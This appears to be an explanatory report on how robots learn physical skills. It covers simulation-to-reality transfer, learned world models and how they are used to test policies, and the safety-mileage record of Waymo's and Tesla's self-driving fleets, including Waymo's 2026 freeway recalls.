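There is more reason to use simulation for finger movements, because people find them hard to demonstrate through a robot. In 2019, OpenAI trained a policy to manipulate a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, using about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months. On the real hand, the policy succeeded in 60% of attempts that required 15 turns of a face and 20% of those that required 26. When OpenAI retested an older block-turning policy on nominally the same hand, its average had dropped from 18.8 successes in a row to 4.0, presumably because the team had since changed the physical setup and the simulator.

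According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), reinforcement learning in simulation is still the main method for turning objects in the hand. Results vary widely with the hand and the task. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), the best policy turned a cube to an average of 2.0 target positions before dropping it, despite system identification and randomization. A small amount of real data can help considerably. The survey describes a robot hand that practiced spinning a pen in simulation, then needed fewer than 50 real recordings to spin more than ten pen-like objects.

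The best recent cube-solving result used no simulated training. *FINGR* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot hand on 435 turns that a person had demonstrated by teleoperation, or about half an hour of data. The hand completed 99% of 300 test turns and solved all ten scrambled cubes, in a little over two minutes each. Its task was easier than OpenAI's in 2019, because the cube had two layers instead of three and the hand could put it down on a table to change its grip. The hand also had touch sensors, and markers on the cube helped the cameras. Even so, half an hour of good demonstrations was enough to learn to solve a cube, so the centuries of simulated practice in OpenAI's project were a property of its method, and are weak evidence of how much experience the skill requires.

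### Why contact is hard to simulate

A walking robot can correct a small error at its next step. In handling objects, a small error can decide the outcome at once. Suppose two fingers press on an object of mass m, each with force F. The object stays put only if friction can carry its weight:

$$2\mu F \geq mg$$

A gripper that presses on a half-kilogram object with 10 newtons from each of two fingers can hold it only if the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.245. If μ is 0.27 in the simulator and 0.22 on the real surface, the grasp holds in simulation but fails in reality. A policy trained across a wide range of friction will learn to squeeze harder, which keeps a wooden block from slipping but can crush a tomato.

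Shape matters as much as friction. In OpenAI's tests, the vision network's estimate of the cube's position was off by 2.6 mm in simulation and 6.5 mm in reality. A 6.5 mm error hardly matters when a robot drops a banana into a bowl, but it will make a peg with a clearance of 1 mm hit the rim of its hole. The outcome then depends on where the parts touch, how they bend, and whether they stick or slide. Randomization can compensate for a wrong parameter value in the simulator, but it cannot add a physical effect that the simulator leaves out.

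Soft objects add a further difficulty. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a simulator has to represent a shirt as thousands of connected points, each of which can stretch, fold and rub against the others. This takes more computing per simulated second and leaves more settings to get wrong. (Simulators that learn from video avoid writing these rules by hand, but make errors of their own.)

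There is correspondingly less evidence of transfer to real robots. The MolmoBot team left out soft objects and tasks that depend heavily on contact because its simulator could not represent them accurately enough. Larchenko's garment-folding system needed new human corrections to move from simulation to real robots. Assembly can in principle be simulated, since engineers can measure rigid parts precisely. But success depends on how well they model each contact, so a result for one connector may be weak evidence about another.

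### Training on simulated and real data together

Developers do not have to choose between the two kinds of data. In joint training, the program draws each example from the simulated set with probability α and from the real set otherwise. *HyperSim* (2026) writes the total error that training reduces as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

where each term measures how badly the policy imitates that set of demonstrations. Simulated examples usually far outnumber real ones, so α is often just below 1.

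Adding simulated demonstrations can improve a policy substantially. In *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026), a policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded 52% of the time, and adding about 1,500 simulated ones raised this to 86%. Power laws from studies of data volume can be used to estimate how much real data this replaced. If failures fell as quickly as for Xu and colleagues' loosest peg, the same improvement would have taken about 550 real demonstrations. At the slower rate in Xiaomi's tests, it would have taken about 6,000. Neither law comes from this task, so these estimates are rough.

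More direct comparisons also show simulated data replacing real data at varying rates. The survey *Physical AI* describes a method that turned a phone scan and one video of a person into thousands of simulated demonstrations, which worked as well as 150 teleoperated ones. The method copied the object's path without calculating forces, so it cannot teach tasks that depend on force. Another method in the survey succeeded 86.25% of the time with simulated data alone, against 97.5% for policies trained on real data, so it failed more than five times as often. In driving, *SimScale* (2025) found that simulated data remained about as helpful when the amount of real data grew tenfold.

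Extra simulated data can also fail to help. *Active Generative Simulation* (2026) increased the number of untargeted simulated demonstrations from 1,600 to 8,000. A robot's successes at stacking cubes rose from 2 of 20 trials to 3, while its successes at putting a mug into a bin fell from 3 to 1. These differences could be chance, but a fivefold increase in good data should have produced a clear improvement. Choosing the data carefully helps more than adding untargeted data. *TUCO* (2026) got better policies from selected simulated demonstrations than from the same number picked at random, and in *Getting Out and Getting Back*, matching the simulated scenes to the real one added 18 percentage points.

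But training on loose variations of a scene can work better than training on an exact copy. In another experiment in the *Physical AI* survey, policies trained on many variations of a real scene succeeded in that scene 90% of the time, compared with 25% for policies trained on a single exact copy. The variations kept what mattered for the task, such as how a cabinet opens, and changed the rest.

Simulated demonstrations can also make reinforcement learning possible. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) trains a policy with reinforcement learning in a simulator while the policy continues to imitate real demonstrations. When the policy started from real demonstrations alone, it had learned almost nothing after three million simulated steps. Training it on simulated demonstrations before reinforcement learning solved this problem.

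### Where real trials are still needed

Simulators are less reliable for choosing between policies than for producing them. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compared two humanoid policies, one trained on 100 simulated demonstrations and the other on 100 real ones. The first did better in simulation (39% to 31%), but the second did slightly better on the real robot (40% to 35%). The difference on the real robot could be chance, but a team relying on the simulator would have kept the first policy.

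Design choices raise the same problem. In *FetchMan*, replacing one image-processing network with another, SigLIP, lowered success in simulation from 67% to 42%, and the SigLIP version never completed the task on the real robot. Yet MolmoBot uses SigLIP and transfers well to real robots. Developers could not have predicted both results from simulation, so they have to test such choices on real machines. Each test that informs the next design is a dependent round.

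The number of such rounds still needed depends on the skill. For walking, balancing and other whole-body motion, developers can do nearly all the learning in simulation and use real robots mainly to measure motors and check the result. They can now do almost as much of the learning in simulation for picking up and placing rigid objects, but still need real trials for the final gains in reliability. For tasks that depend on exact forces, tight fits or soft materials, robots still need real experience to learn the skill itself. Luo and colleagues' humanoid learned to balance in simulation, but learned to handle objects from between 200 and 3,900 teleoperated recordings per task, with an average success rate of 75%.

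After training in a simulator, a policy may need only a short period of practice on real robots. MolmoBot's 79.2% success rate happens to equal that of AgiBot's phone-packing policy before a day of practice on a fleet of robots raised the latter to 98.3%. MolmoBot would probably need longer, because it handles many objects in many rooms instead of one box at a workstation. But if policies trained in simulators improve at a roughly similar rate, and developers have enough robots, real practice on such tasks would take days or weeks.

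## Tests of learned world models

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next, given the present scene and an action. It learns from recordings, whereas engineers write the rules of a physics simulator by hand. With enough recordings of towels, for example, it can learn how a towel bends without anyone having to work out the rules.

To train a world model, a program gives a neural network the camera images from one moment of a recording, along with the motion the robot made next. The network predicts the images that follow, and the program adjusts it to reduce the difference between its prediction and the recording. Some world models generate full video, while others save computing by predicting only features, a list of numbers that summarizes each image.

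*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a feature-predicting model from Meta that needed under 62 hours of robot video to learn what robot commands do. Its network for summarizing images had already trained on over a million hours of internet video, which contained no robot commands. The robot video consisted of four-second clips of one type of arm, with no labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded. A hundred arms could record that much video in under 40 minutes.

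Developers use world models to train policies on simulated experience, to compare possible actions before a robot moves, and to estimate how a finished policy will perform on a real robot.

### One cycle of imagined practice

*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) was an early demonstration of training real robots through practice inside a world model. The robot acts with its current policy while a computer stores the sensor readings. The world model learns from these readings to predict the next features and the reward, a score for how well the task is going.

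Imagined practice starts from a recorded moment. The policy chooses an action, and the world model predicts the resulting features and reward. The policy then chooses its next action from those predicted features, without a new camera image, and this repeats for 16 steps. Another network estimates later reward. The program adjusts the policy to favor actions with higher total reward, and the robot switches to the new version. One GPU runs this practice in batches of about 16,000 while the robot keeps moving and adding to the stored data.

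Because each prediction becomes the input to the next, small errors build up. As a simple illustration, suppose that every step adds a new error ε and multiplies the existing error by g. After T steps the error is

$$e_T = \varepsilon\,\frac{g^T - 1}{g - 1}$$

If ε is 1 mm and g is 1.1, the error is 36 mm after 16 steps and more than a metre after 50. An error of 36 mm may already put the imagined gripper on the wrong side of a cup's rim.

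Practice can make such errors worse, because training favors the actions that the model predicts will earn a high reward. If the model wrongly predicts that a missed grasp still lifts the cup, the policy can learn to miss. Short sequences that start from real recordings limit the damage. Developers also train world models on their own predictions to make them better at correcting earlier errors.

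### Practice with less real experience, or none

In Wu and colleagues' best-known test, a four-legged robot started on its back and learned to walk in about an hour, without demonstrations or a simulator. It rolled over within five minutes and stood up about 20 minutes later. With a standard learning method that has no world model, the robot learned to roll over in the same hour, but not to stand or walk. The team reports a single training run, so luck may account for some of the difference.

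Using learned world models, two robot arms took 8 and 10 hours to learn to move objects between bins at close to the speed of a person controlling the arm. The methods without a world model settled into picking up an object and dropping it in the same bin. On a simpler task, steering a wheeled robot to a fixed spot, a method without a world model did just as well.

These robots still had to supply fresh experience throughout training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap removed that requirement in the video game Minecraft. Their agent, Dreamer 4, had to find diamonds, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An earlier version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had found diamonds within 100 million steps of its own play, or about 58 days at the game's normal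 speed. Dreamer 4 instead trained on 2,541 hours of recorded human play and then practiced inside its world model, never playing the actual game during training.

The difference affects how much calendar time training takes. A thousand people recording at once could produce 2,541 hours of play in an afternoon, and Dreamer 4 moved the rounds of practice that depend on earlier rounds into a data centre.

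In 1,000 test games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. A policy built on a large vision-language model and trained only to imitate the same recordings made the pickaxe 11% of the time. Hafner and colleagues also compared their agent before and after imagined practice and found that practice helped more with the harder items, so it added skill that imitation had not extracted from the recordings. But a 0.7% success rate at finding diamonds is very far from the reliability that paid physical work requires.

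### Planning by comparing predictions

A robot can also use a world model without training a policy. *V-JEPA 2* starts from a picture of the desired result. For each movement, a program tries 800 candidate actions in the world model, keeps those whose predicted features are closest to those of the goal picture, and draws new candidates near them. After ten rounds, the robot makes one movement, takes a new image and starts again.

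The team tested this on arms in two laboratories absent from the training data. The arms picked up and placed a cup in 80% of 20 trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a policy trained by imitation on a much larger collection of robot data, succeeded in 15% and 10%. However, people gave the planner pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final result, and had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well. Each movement also took 16 seconds to plan, so planning the 18 movements allowed for a pick-and-place task took about five minutes.

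A planner can instead choose among actions that existing policies propose. *Ropedia W0* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by generating a video of each proposal's likely outcome, scoring the videos with a separate network, and having the robot carry out the best-scoring plan. On a real humanoid, this achieved 55% task progress, a measure that gives partial credit, compared with 45% for the best single policy and 26% for choosing a proposal at random.

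The same team found that a world model can be a good starting point for a policy. On a real humanoid, a policy built from their video network completed an average of 56.7% of the task, compared with 33.3% for the same design with its usual starting network and 50.0% for an established humanoid policy.

### What more computing and more data improved

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, tested whether larger world models predict better and whether better predictions help real robots. They trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of data with recorded actions, from 12 kinds of robot. They then measured the average error over nine imagined steps in scenes that the models had not trained on. The lowest error for a given amount of computing, C, followed

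$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\,\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

where A, α and γ are fitted constants and E is the error that remains however much computing the team uses. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters accurately predicted the errors of the larger ones.

On real-robot recordings, the fitted formula implies that increasing compute from 10²⁰ to 10²² operations cut the removable part of the error by a factor of about 4.4. But at the largest amount tested, the total error was already within a few percent of E. Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress will probably require more, and more varied, robot data rather than larger models alone. However, part of the remaining error came from the training method, since E fell when the team trained the models on sequences of ten predictions instead of two and used some sharper images.

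Better prediction did improve planning. In simulation, models could move an arm to a target after about 10²⁰ operations of training, but could push an object towards one only after about 10²². On a real arm, the results improved with model size but fell as the tasks became harder:

| System | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
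| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The comparison with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 is loose because π0.5 received written instructions, while RoboJEPA received a picture of the goal. RoboJEPA's results are also not directly comparable with the earlier 80% and 65%, because its planner had no pictures of intermediate stages.

Ropedia W0 tested the effect of more human data rather than more computing power. Liu and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 hours of first-person human video, then on a mixture that included about 3,000 hours of robot video. They drew human and robot hands as skeletons over the images so that one model could use either kind of recording. Predictions for both people and robots improved steadily as they added more human video.

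Human video also reduced the robot data needed to adapt the model to a new humanoid. The model predicted more accurately with 1% of the available robot data than the same network did with all of the data but without the team's pre-training. When both versions used all the robot data, the team's pre-training lowered squared pixel error by about 40%. These comparisons measure image accuracy, so they do not show that human video would replace 99% of the robot data needed to complete a task. But they suggest that developers can gather much of a world model's training data from people working in parallel.

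### Scoring policies before real trials

According to *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a world model's scores should preserve the ranking of policies, their success rates and risks. Realistic video alone does not make a world model good for testing policies.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to test robot policies. Eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot chose actions based on generated images of four camera views, and Veo generated the images that would follow. People watched the eight-second videos and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The team then compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials.

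In familiar scenes, Veo ranked the policies accurately. When the team changed the scenes, Veo also correctly predicted that the best policy's performance would drop least with extra toys on the table, more with a new background, and most with an unfamiliar object to handle. But the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. With unfamiliar objects, all the policies did poorly, which made them hard to tell apart.

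Other teams have since reported stronger correlations. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained its world model on robots playing with objects unsupervised, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) trained on failures as well as successes. *PrimeSim* (2026) and *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared world models with physics simulators instead of with real robots. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that predicted and measured scores lie on a straight line, even if they are not equal.

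| Test | Compared with | Policies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | Real robot | One, under several changes | 0.86 |
| *PlayWorld* | Real robot | Various | 0.88 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Real robot | Six | 0.98 |
| Liu and colleagues | Real humanoid | Three, plus a human operator | 0.996 |
| *PrimeSim* | Simulator | Eight | 0.99 |
| *WorldFailBench*, best model | Simulator | Five | 0.60 |

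The highest figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The correlation of 0.996 was calculated from four points, one of them an expert operator. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* gave the world model the actions that each policy had already chosen and used it to predict their outcome. This tests prediction fairly, but it doesn't replace a real trial if the actions came from one. Tests in which the policy responds to generated images are closer to what developers need.

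A model can also have a high correlation and still fail to identify the best policy. *PrimeSim* compared its model with another video generator adapted to the same tasks. That generator's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the simulator's. The three best policies actually succeeded 79%, 82% and 85% of the time, but the generator estimated about 67%, 69% and 67%, so a team relying on it would have passed over the best one. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight policies correctly.

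Other models overestimate how often a policy succeeds. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that ordinary world models often showed the task being completed after a failed grasp. Its correction reduced the average error in estimated success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. World models are even worse at showing why a policy fails. In *WorldFailBench*, seven models' estimates of how often planning and execution failures occurred were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. Developers who used such results to choose their next training data could fix the wrong weakness.

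These errors matter most near the end of development. PrimeSim was off by 2.8 points on average, which is accurate enough to reject a policy that succeeds half the time but not to distinguish 97% from 99%. Establishing high reliability still requires real trials, but many robots can run them at once. If each of the 1,600 real trials in the Veo study lasted eight seconds, they took under four hours of robot time, not counting set-up. World models may therefore save more labor than calendar time in testing, except where real trials are dangerous or slow to prepare.

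### Recombination and missing facts

A world model can recombine what its data contain, but it cannot reveal a physical fact that nobody has measured. Suppose a factory adopts a new coating, and no recording contains any evidence of how slippery it is. The recordings would be the same whether the coating was slippery or sticky, so the world model would be the same too. A robot could learn which it was by touching the coating, but not from a million hours of imagined practice.

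Information theory expresses this limit as the data-processing inequality:

$$I(\theta;\,\text{imagined experience}) \leq I(\theta;\,\text{recordings})$$

Here θ is the unknown fact, and I measures how much information one thing carries about another. Practice inside the model cannot add information about θ that was missing from all the model's training data.

Despite this limit, a robot can get better at using facts that its world model already contains, as Dreamer 4 did with its recordings. Similarly, someone who has just read the rules of chess has all the facts needed to play well, but still needs practice. The recordings may also contain indirect evidence about the new coating, for example if it looks and behaves like an older one.

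Hafner and colleagues also ran a controlled test of recombination with Dreamer 4. They trained its world model on video from all three regions of Minecraft but included the players' actions for only one. In the other two, which look very different, the model still gained 76% to 80% of the improvement in prediction that full action records would have given. It had combined the effects of actions learned in one region with the appearance of the others. When the team left out video of one region altogether, the model predicted scenes there poorly.

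Similar recombination can reveal unsafe behavior in real robots. Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to add hazards to familiar scenes. In one generated video, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, a robot closed a laptop while scissors were still on it. The team reproduced both mistakes with real robots and props.

Waymo uses the same idea for driving. The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. It generates both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can change the driving, the road layout or the scene, partly through written instructions. Waymo says it uses the model to test its driving software on events too rare to record in large numbers, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. The model can learn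 what an elephant looks like from general video, and how such a scene would appear to the car's sensors from the fleet's recordings. But it cannot learn how a new tire grips on ice from either source unless the data include evidence about that tire.

One of Wu and colleagues' robot arms trained after sundown, so it had no data on sunlight, and its performance collapsed when sunlight first fell across the scene. It needed about five hours of further real experience to recover. A fleet working at different times of day could have recorded sunlit scenes in advance, because collecting that data didn't depend on the arm learning its task first.

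Demonstrations contain few failures, which helps to explain why a world model trained on them might generate success after a missed grasp. Different policies may fail in similar ways. *PlayWorld* collected its data with a single play policy, but its model predicted the results of quite different policies well. If that holds more widely, robots can gather much of the necessary experience of failure in parallel, before the policy that will use it exists.

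No experiment has measured what share of robot learning is recombination. The share appears large for moving familiar objects in new places, as V-JEPA 2 did in unfamiliar laboratories, and is probably smaller for tasks that depend on exact contact. Choromanski and colleagues report that contact with small objects remains hard to generate, and in one of their videos an object appeared from nowhere as the gripper touched another. More varied recordings should fix some of these errors, and developers can collect them in parallel. Developers still need dependent rounds when an improved policy reaches situations that the recordings do not cover, and such a round can take months if the missing information is about wear.

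## The record of self-driving fleets

Self-driving cars have been gathering physical experience in parallel for longer than any other robots. Google began testing them in 2009, in the project that became Waymo. By 2015 Google had a fleet of 55 cars and had logged about 1.3 million miles of autonomous driving, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. By November 2026 Waymo had 4,488 driverless cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If each of them drove ten hours a day at 25 mph, together they would cover 1.3 million miles in just over a day.

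### Waymo's thousands of cars and Tesla's millions

Waymo's driverless service took eleven years to reach the public and then grew quickly. The table uses dates and mileage from IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers. Later figures come from *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) and *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

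| Date | Service | Driverless miles |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Phoenix opens to the public | 74,000 in Phoenix that year |
| 2022 and 2023 | San Francisco, then Los Angeles | |
| 2024 | | 20.9 million in Phoenix that year |
| November 2025 | Passengers can take freeway trips in California | |
| June 2026 | | More than 270 million in total |
| November 2026 | 13 operating areas and over 500,000 rides a week, with freeways suspended | |

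Mileage in Phoenix roughly quadrupled each year between 2020 and 2024. Remote staff still help the cars when they run into problems.

Tesla began with the cars it sells to the public. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software drives the car, but the owner must watch the road and take over when necessary. The software had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September 2026, according to a Chinese-language account of Tesla's quarterly results (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). That is nearly 400 times the number of cars in Waymo's fleet.

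European figures allow a rough estimate of how far those subscribers have driven. More than 100,000 users there had driven about 100 million miles, or around 1,000 miles each. At the same average, 1.74 million subscribers would have driven 1.7 billion miles, six times Waymo's driverless total. The real figure is probably much higher, because many American owners have used the software for years.

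Tesla has driven far fewer miles without a supervisor in the car. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August that the company's taxis in Austin appeared to be operating fully autonomously. Unsupervised mileage rose from 380,000 in late July to over a million by September 3, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026), and to nearly two million by the end of September, according to 苏.

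On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include supervised driving. For all of it to be driverless, weekly mileage would have had to grow by 20 to 25% a week for two months. This is possible, since Tesla reported double-digit weekly growth in the autumn.

Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas in early December, and Tesla planned to add Miami on December 10. In one week of October, Tesla's taxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's did, but Waymo still drove seven times as many miles a week nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Tesla owners must still supervise their own cars, which Tesla has promised to change in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important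 shareholder question on its earnings call*).

The company with by far the most miles was therefore not the first to run a large driverless service. Mileage alone doesn't determine which company gets there first, but this comparison is only weak evidence of how much mileage helps. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar and use detailed maps of a limited set of areas, while Tesla relies on cameras and lets owners use its software almost anywhere. This made Tesla's problem harder, and its extra miles may have helped a great deal without fully compensating for the added difficulty.

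Miles supervised by an owner also provide different data from driverless miles. When an owner takes over, the recording shows that something may have gone wrong and how a person dealt with it, much like a coach's correction of a robot, but not what the car would have done next. A driverless car has to deal with the consequences of its own decision, sometimes with remote help, so its recording includes them.

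### How many miles prove a car safe

Kalra and Paddock wanted to know how far autonomous cars must drive to show that they are at least as safe as people. Suppose the human death rate is F per mile and the test cars drive n miles without a death. To be confident to degree C that their death rate is no higher than F, they need

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}$$

American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. If someone died during the test, it would need more miles. Measuring the death rate precisely, or showing that the cars are somewhat safer than human drivers, would also take far more driving.

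The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph. The last column uses the same arithmetic for a million cars that each drive an hour a day. The lower two rows assume an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the test must establish | Miles | 100 cars | A million cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than the human rate, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years | 11 days |
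| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | About a year |
| Death rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 500 years | 15 months |
| Injury rate 20% below the human rate | 161 million | 7.3 years | 6 days |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release, and they recommended simulation and other tests to supplement driving. A million cars would shorten the road test, but putting that many on the road is itself a release. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would kill about three people in the first 11 days. Putting a safety driver in each car would reduce the danger, but the test would then measure the driver and the software together.

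Waymo has published the largest comparison with human drivers so far. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and in 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse. The evidence on injuries is strong. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about 208 reported injuries over that distance, and 82% fewer would be 37. These numbers are only illustrative, because Waymo counted crashes instead of injuries and used a more closely matched human benchmark, but luck could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

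A record of 270 million miles is barely enough to draw any conclusion about deaths. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have a one-in-twenty chance of causing none.

### Why new software restarts the count

Waymo drove its 270 million miles with many versions of its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that these changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the total, because the current system may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. The strictest approach is to count only the miles driven since the last major change.

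Cars can share the work of testing one version, but the next version has to wait until someone has built it, often using what the last one got wrong. Proof is therefore parallel within a release and serial across releases. If a company makes k major releases, spends b days building each one and needs M miles to prove it, the total time is

$$\text{time} = k\left(b + \frac{M}{N\,v}\right)$$

where N is the number of cars and v is the miles each drives per day. With 4,488 cars and 250 miles a day, RAND's minimum takes about eight months per release, so Waymo could not complete it for two versions in one year. Completing it in a month would take about 37,000 cars. For the million cars in the table, ten releases would take 110 days of driving, plus the time to build each one.

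A company can sometimes count part of an old version's driving record as evidence for a new version. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, describes research on how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Later work by the same researchers allows for changes to the car or its use. As a simple illustration, suppose the old version drove 275 million miles without a death and engineers can justify counting 80% of them towards the new one. The new version then needs only 55 million more to reach the same total.

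But that 80% is a judgement. If an update introduces a fault that appears once in 50 million miles, the miles driven before the update contain no evidence of it. According to the message, strong claims remain hard to prove, and engineers' confidence after a period of safe driving still depends heavily on how confident they were beforehand.

### What half a million hours of driving taught

Training a self-driving system takes far fewer miles than proving that it is safe. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used about 500,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, cut into 59.8 million half-minute segments. After filtering, the dataset held 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving. A fleet the size of Waymo's could record that many hours in ten days.

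The team trained 84 models to predict how the Waymo car and the road users around it would move over the next 11 seconds, given the previous five. Prediction error fell with computing power C according to

$$L(C) = a\,C^{b} + L_{\infty}$$

where a and b are fitted constants, with b negative, and L∞ is the remaining error. Baniodeh and colleagues don't know whether L∞ reflects how unpredictable traffic is or only the limits of their experiment, such as the size of the dataset and the simplified description of each scene.

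The best way to use ten times as much computing power was to make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were also about one-fiftieth the size of language models trained with the same computing power, so they could process more examples. If this holds for other robots, their developers will need large amounts of data even for fairly small models.

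Better prediction also led to better driving in simulation. The team adapted its models to steer a car through 30-second scenes, and counted a failure if the car got much further than the human driver had, fell well behind, or caused a collision. Failures became steadily less common as computing power grew. None of the training data came from cars driving themselves, so people could have recorded all of it in parallel, without waiting for results from an earlier round. But the test measured how closely the car matched ordinary human driving, which is much easier to show than the ability to avoid rare accidents.

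Each car also records the traffic around it, which multiplies the data a fleet can collect. Models trained without the Waymo car's own path still learned to predict it from the paths of other road users. Ten miles of observing other road users were worth two to three miles of the car's own driving.

### Finding the rare miles

Most miles add little new information. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that uneventful behavior, such as driving straight, dominates their recordings. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes driving models trained by imitation whose scores approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. These scores are averages over many scenes, so they can level off while the models still handle unusual ones badly.

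Peng Pai, who works on world models at a company that makes street-cleaning robots, says in 虎嗅网's *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026), a Chinese-language discussion of robot data, that a model may learn almost nothing from 100 km of driving along an empty road at midday but more from a single plastic bag at a busy market junction. The bag can expose a difference between how lidar and cameras judge a soft obstacle.

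A larger fleet encounters such events more often. If a situation arises once in ten million miles on average, RAND's hundred cars would encounter it about every five and a half months, and the million cars would encounter it two or three times a day. Waymo's training set, at 5.6 million miles, would have a 43% chance of including it at least once. A situation ten times as rare would take ten times as many miles to encounter.

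A developer then has to find the useful moments among a huge number of dull ones. A car can flag a recording when a person takes over or when something happens that its software didn't predict. Engineers can also search old recordings for similar scenes. If one segment in 10,000 shows a closed lane, a random million segments would contain about 100 examples, while a search of Waymo's 59.8 million would find nearly 6,000.

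Peng recommends having a large vision-language model discard irrelevant clips and mark unusual ones, so that people can concentrate on the clips that most confuse the robot's model. Peng also says that engineers can now rebuild a difficult case in simulation and vary it within hours. Waymo's world model can generate further variations. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a study of 30,000 hours of driving in which increasing the share of rare situations brought significant gains. Selecting data this way lets a fleet learn more without driving further, but engineers can search only for problems that they or their software have already detected.

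### Closed lanes on the freeway

Such a problem appeared in service when Waymo's cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes. In May 2026, six months after the first passenger trips on California's freeways, Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide because of incidents around construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars because its cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Freeway rides returned gradually from late July.

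The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated its software on November 6, but within days three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. Another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

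California barred Waymo from its freeways on November 11, and the company then suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere. On November 19 it filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for cars failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway incidents. It was still developing a fix for the closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, but had reportedly sent out an update for the hand signals.

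More recordings alone might not have prevented this, because Baniodeh and colleagues' dataset already included freeways, construction zones and road closures. The cause may have been particular combinations of these, or a fault outside the part of the system that predicts and plans motion.

Because the fleet was large, it did quickly become clear that the fix had failed. Eight incidents in 37 days is one every four or five days. At that rate, two weeks without an incident would show, with 95% confidence, that an update had reduced the problem. Showing a tenfold reduction would take about 20 weeks without an incident, or two weeks with ten times as many cars on freeways. The suspension removed most of this advantage. Waymo can still test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, but its driverless fleet no longer collects evidence there.

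### What else took the time

Developers spent part of the 17 years since 2009 waiting for better sensors, computers and learning methods, and part on things other than learning, so the whole period is not a measure of how long a machine needs to learn to drive. The closed-lane problem is the clearest recent example of a delay caused by learning, since two attempts over six months failed to fix it. Even in that case, regulators and public trust partly determine how soon Waymo can try again on freeways without a driver.

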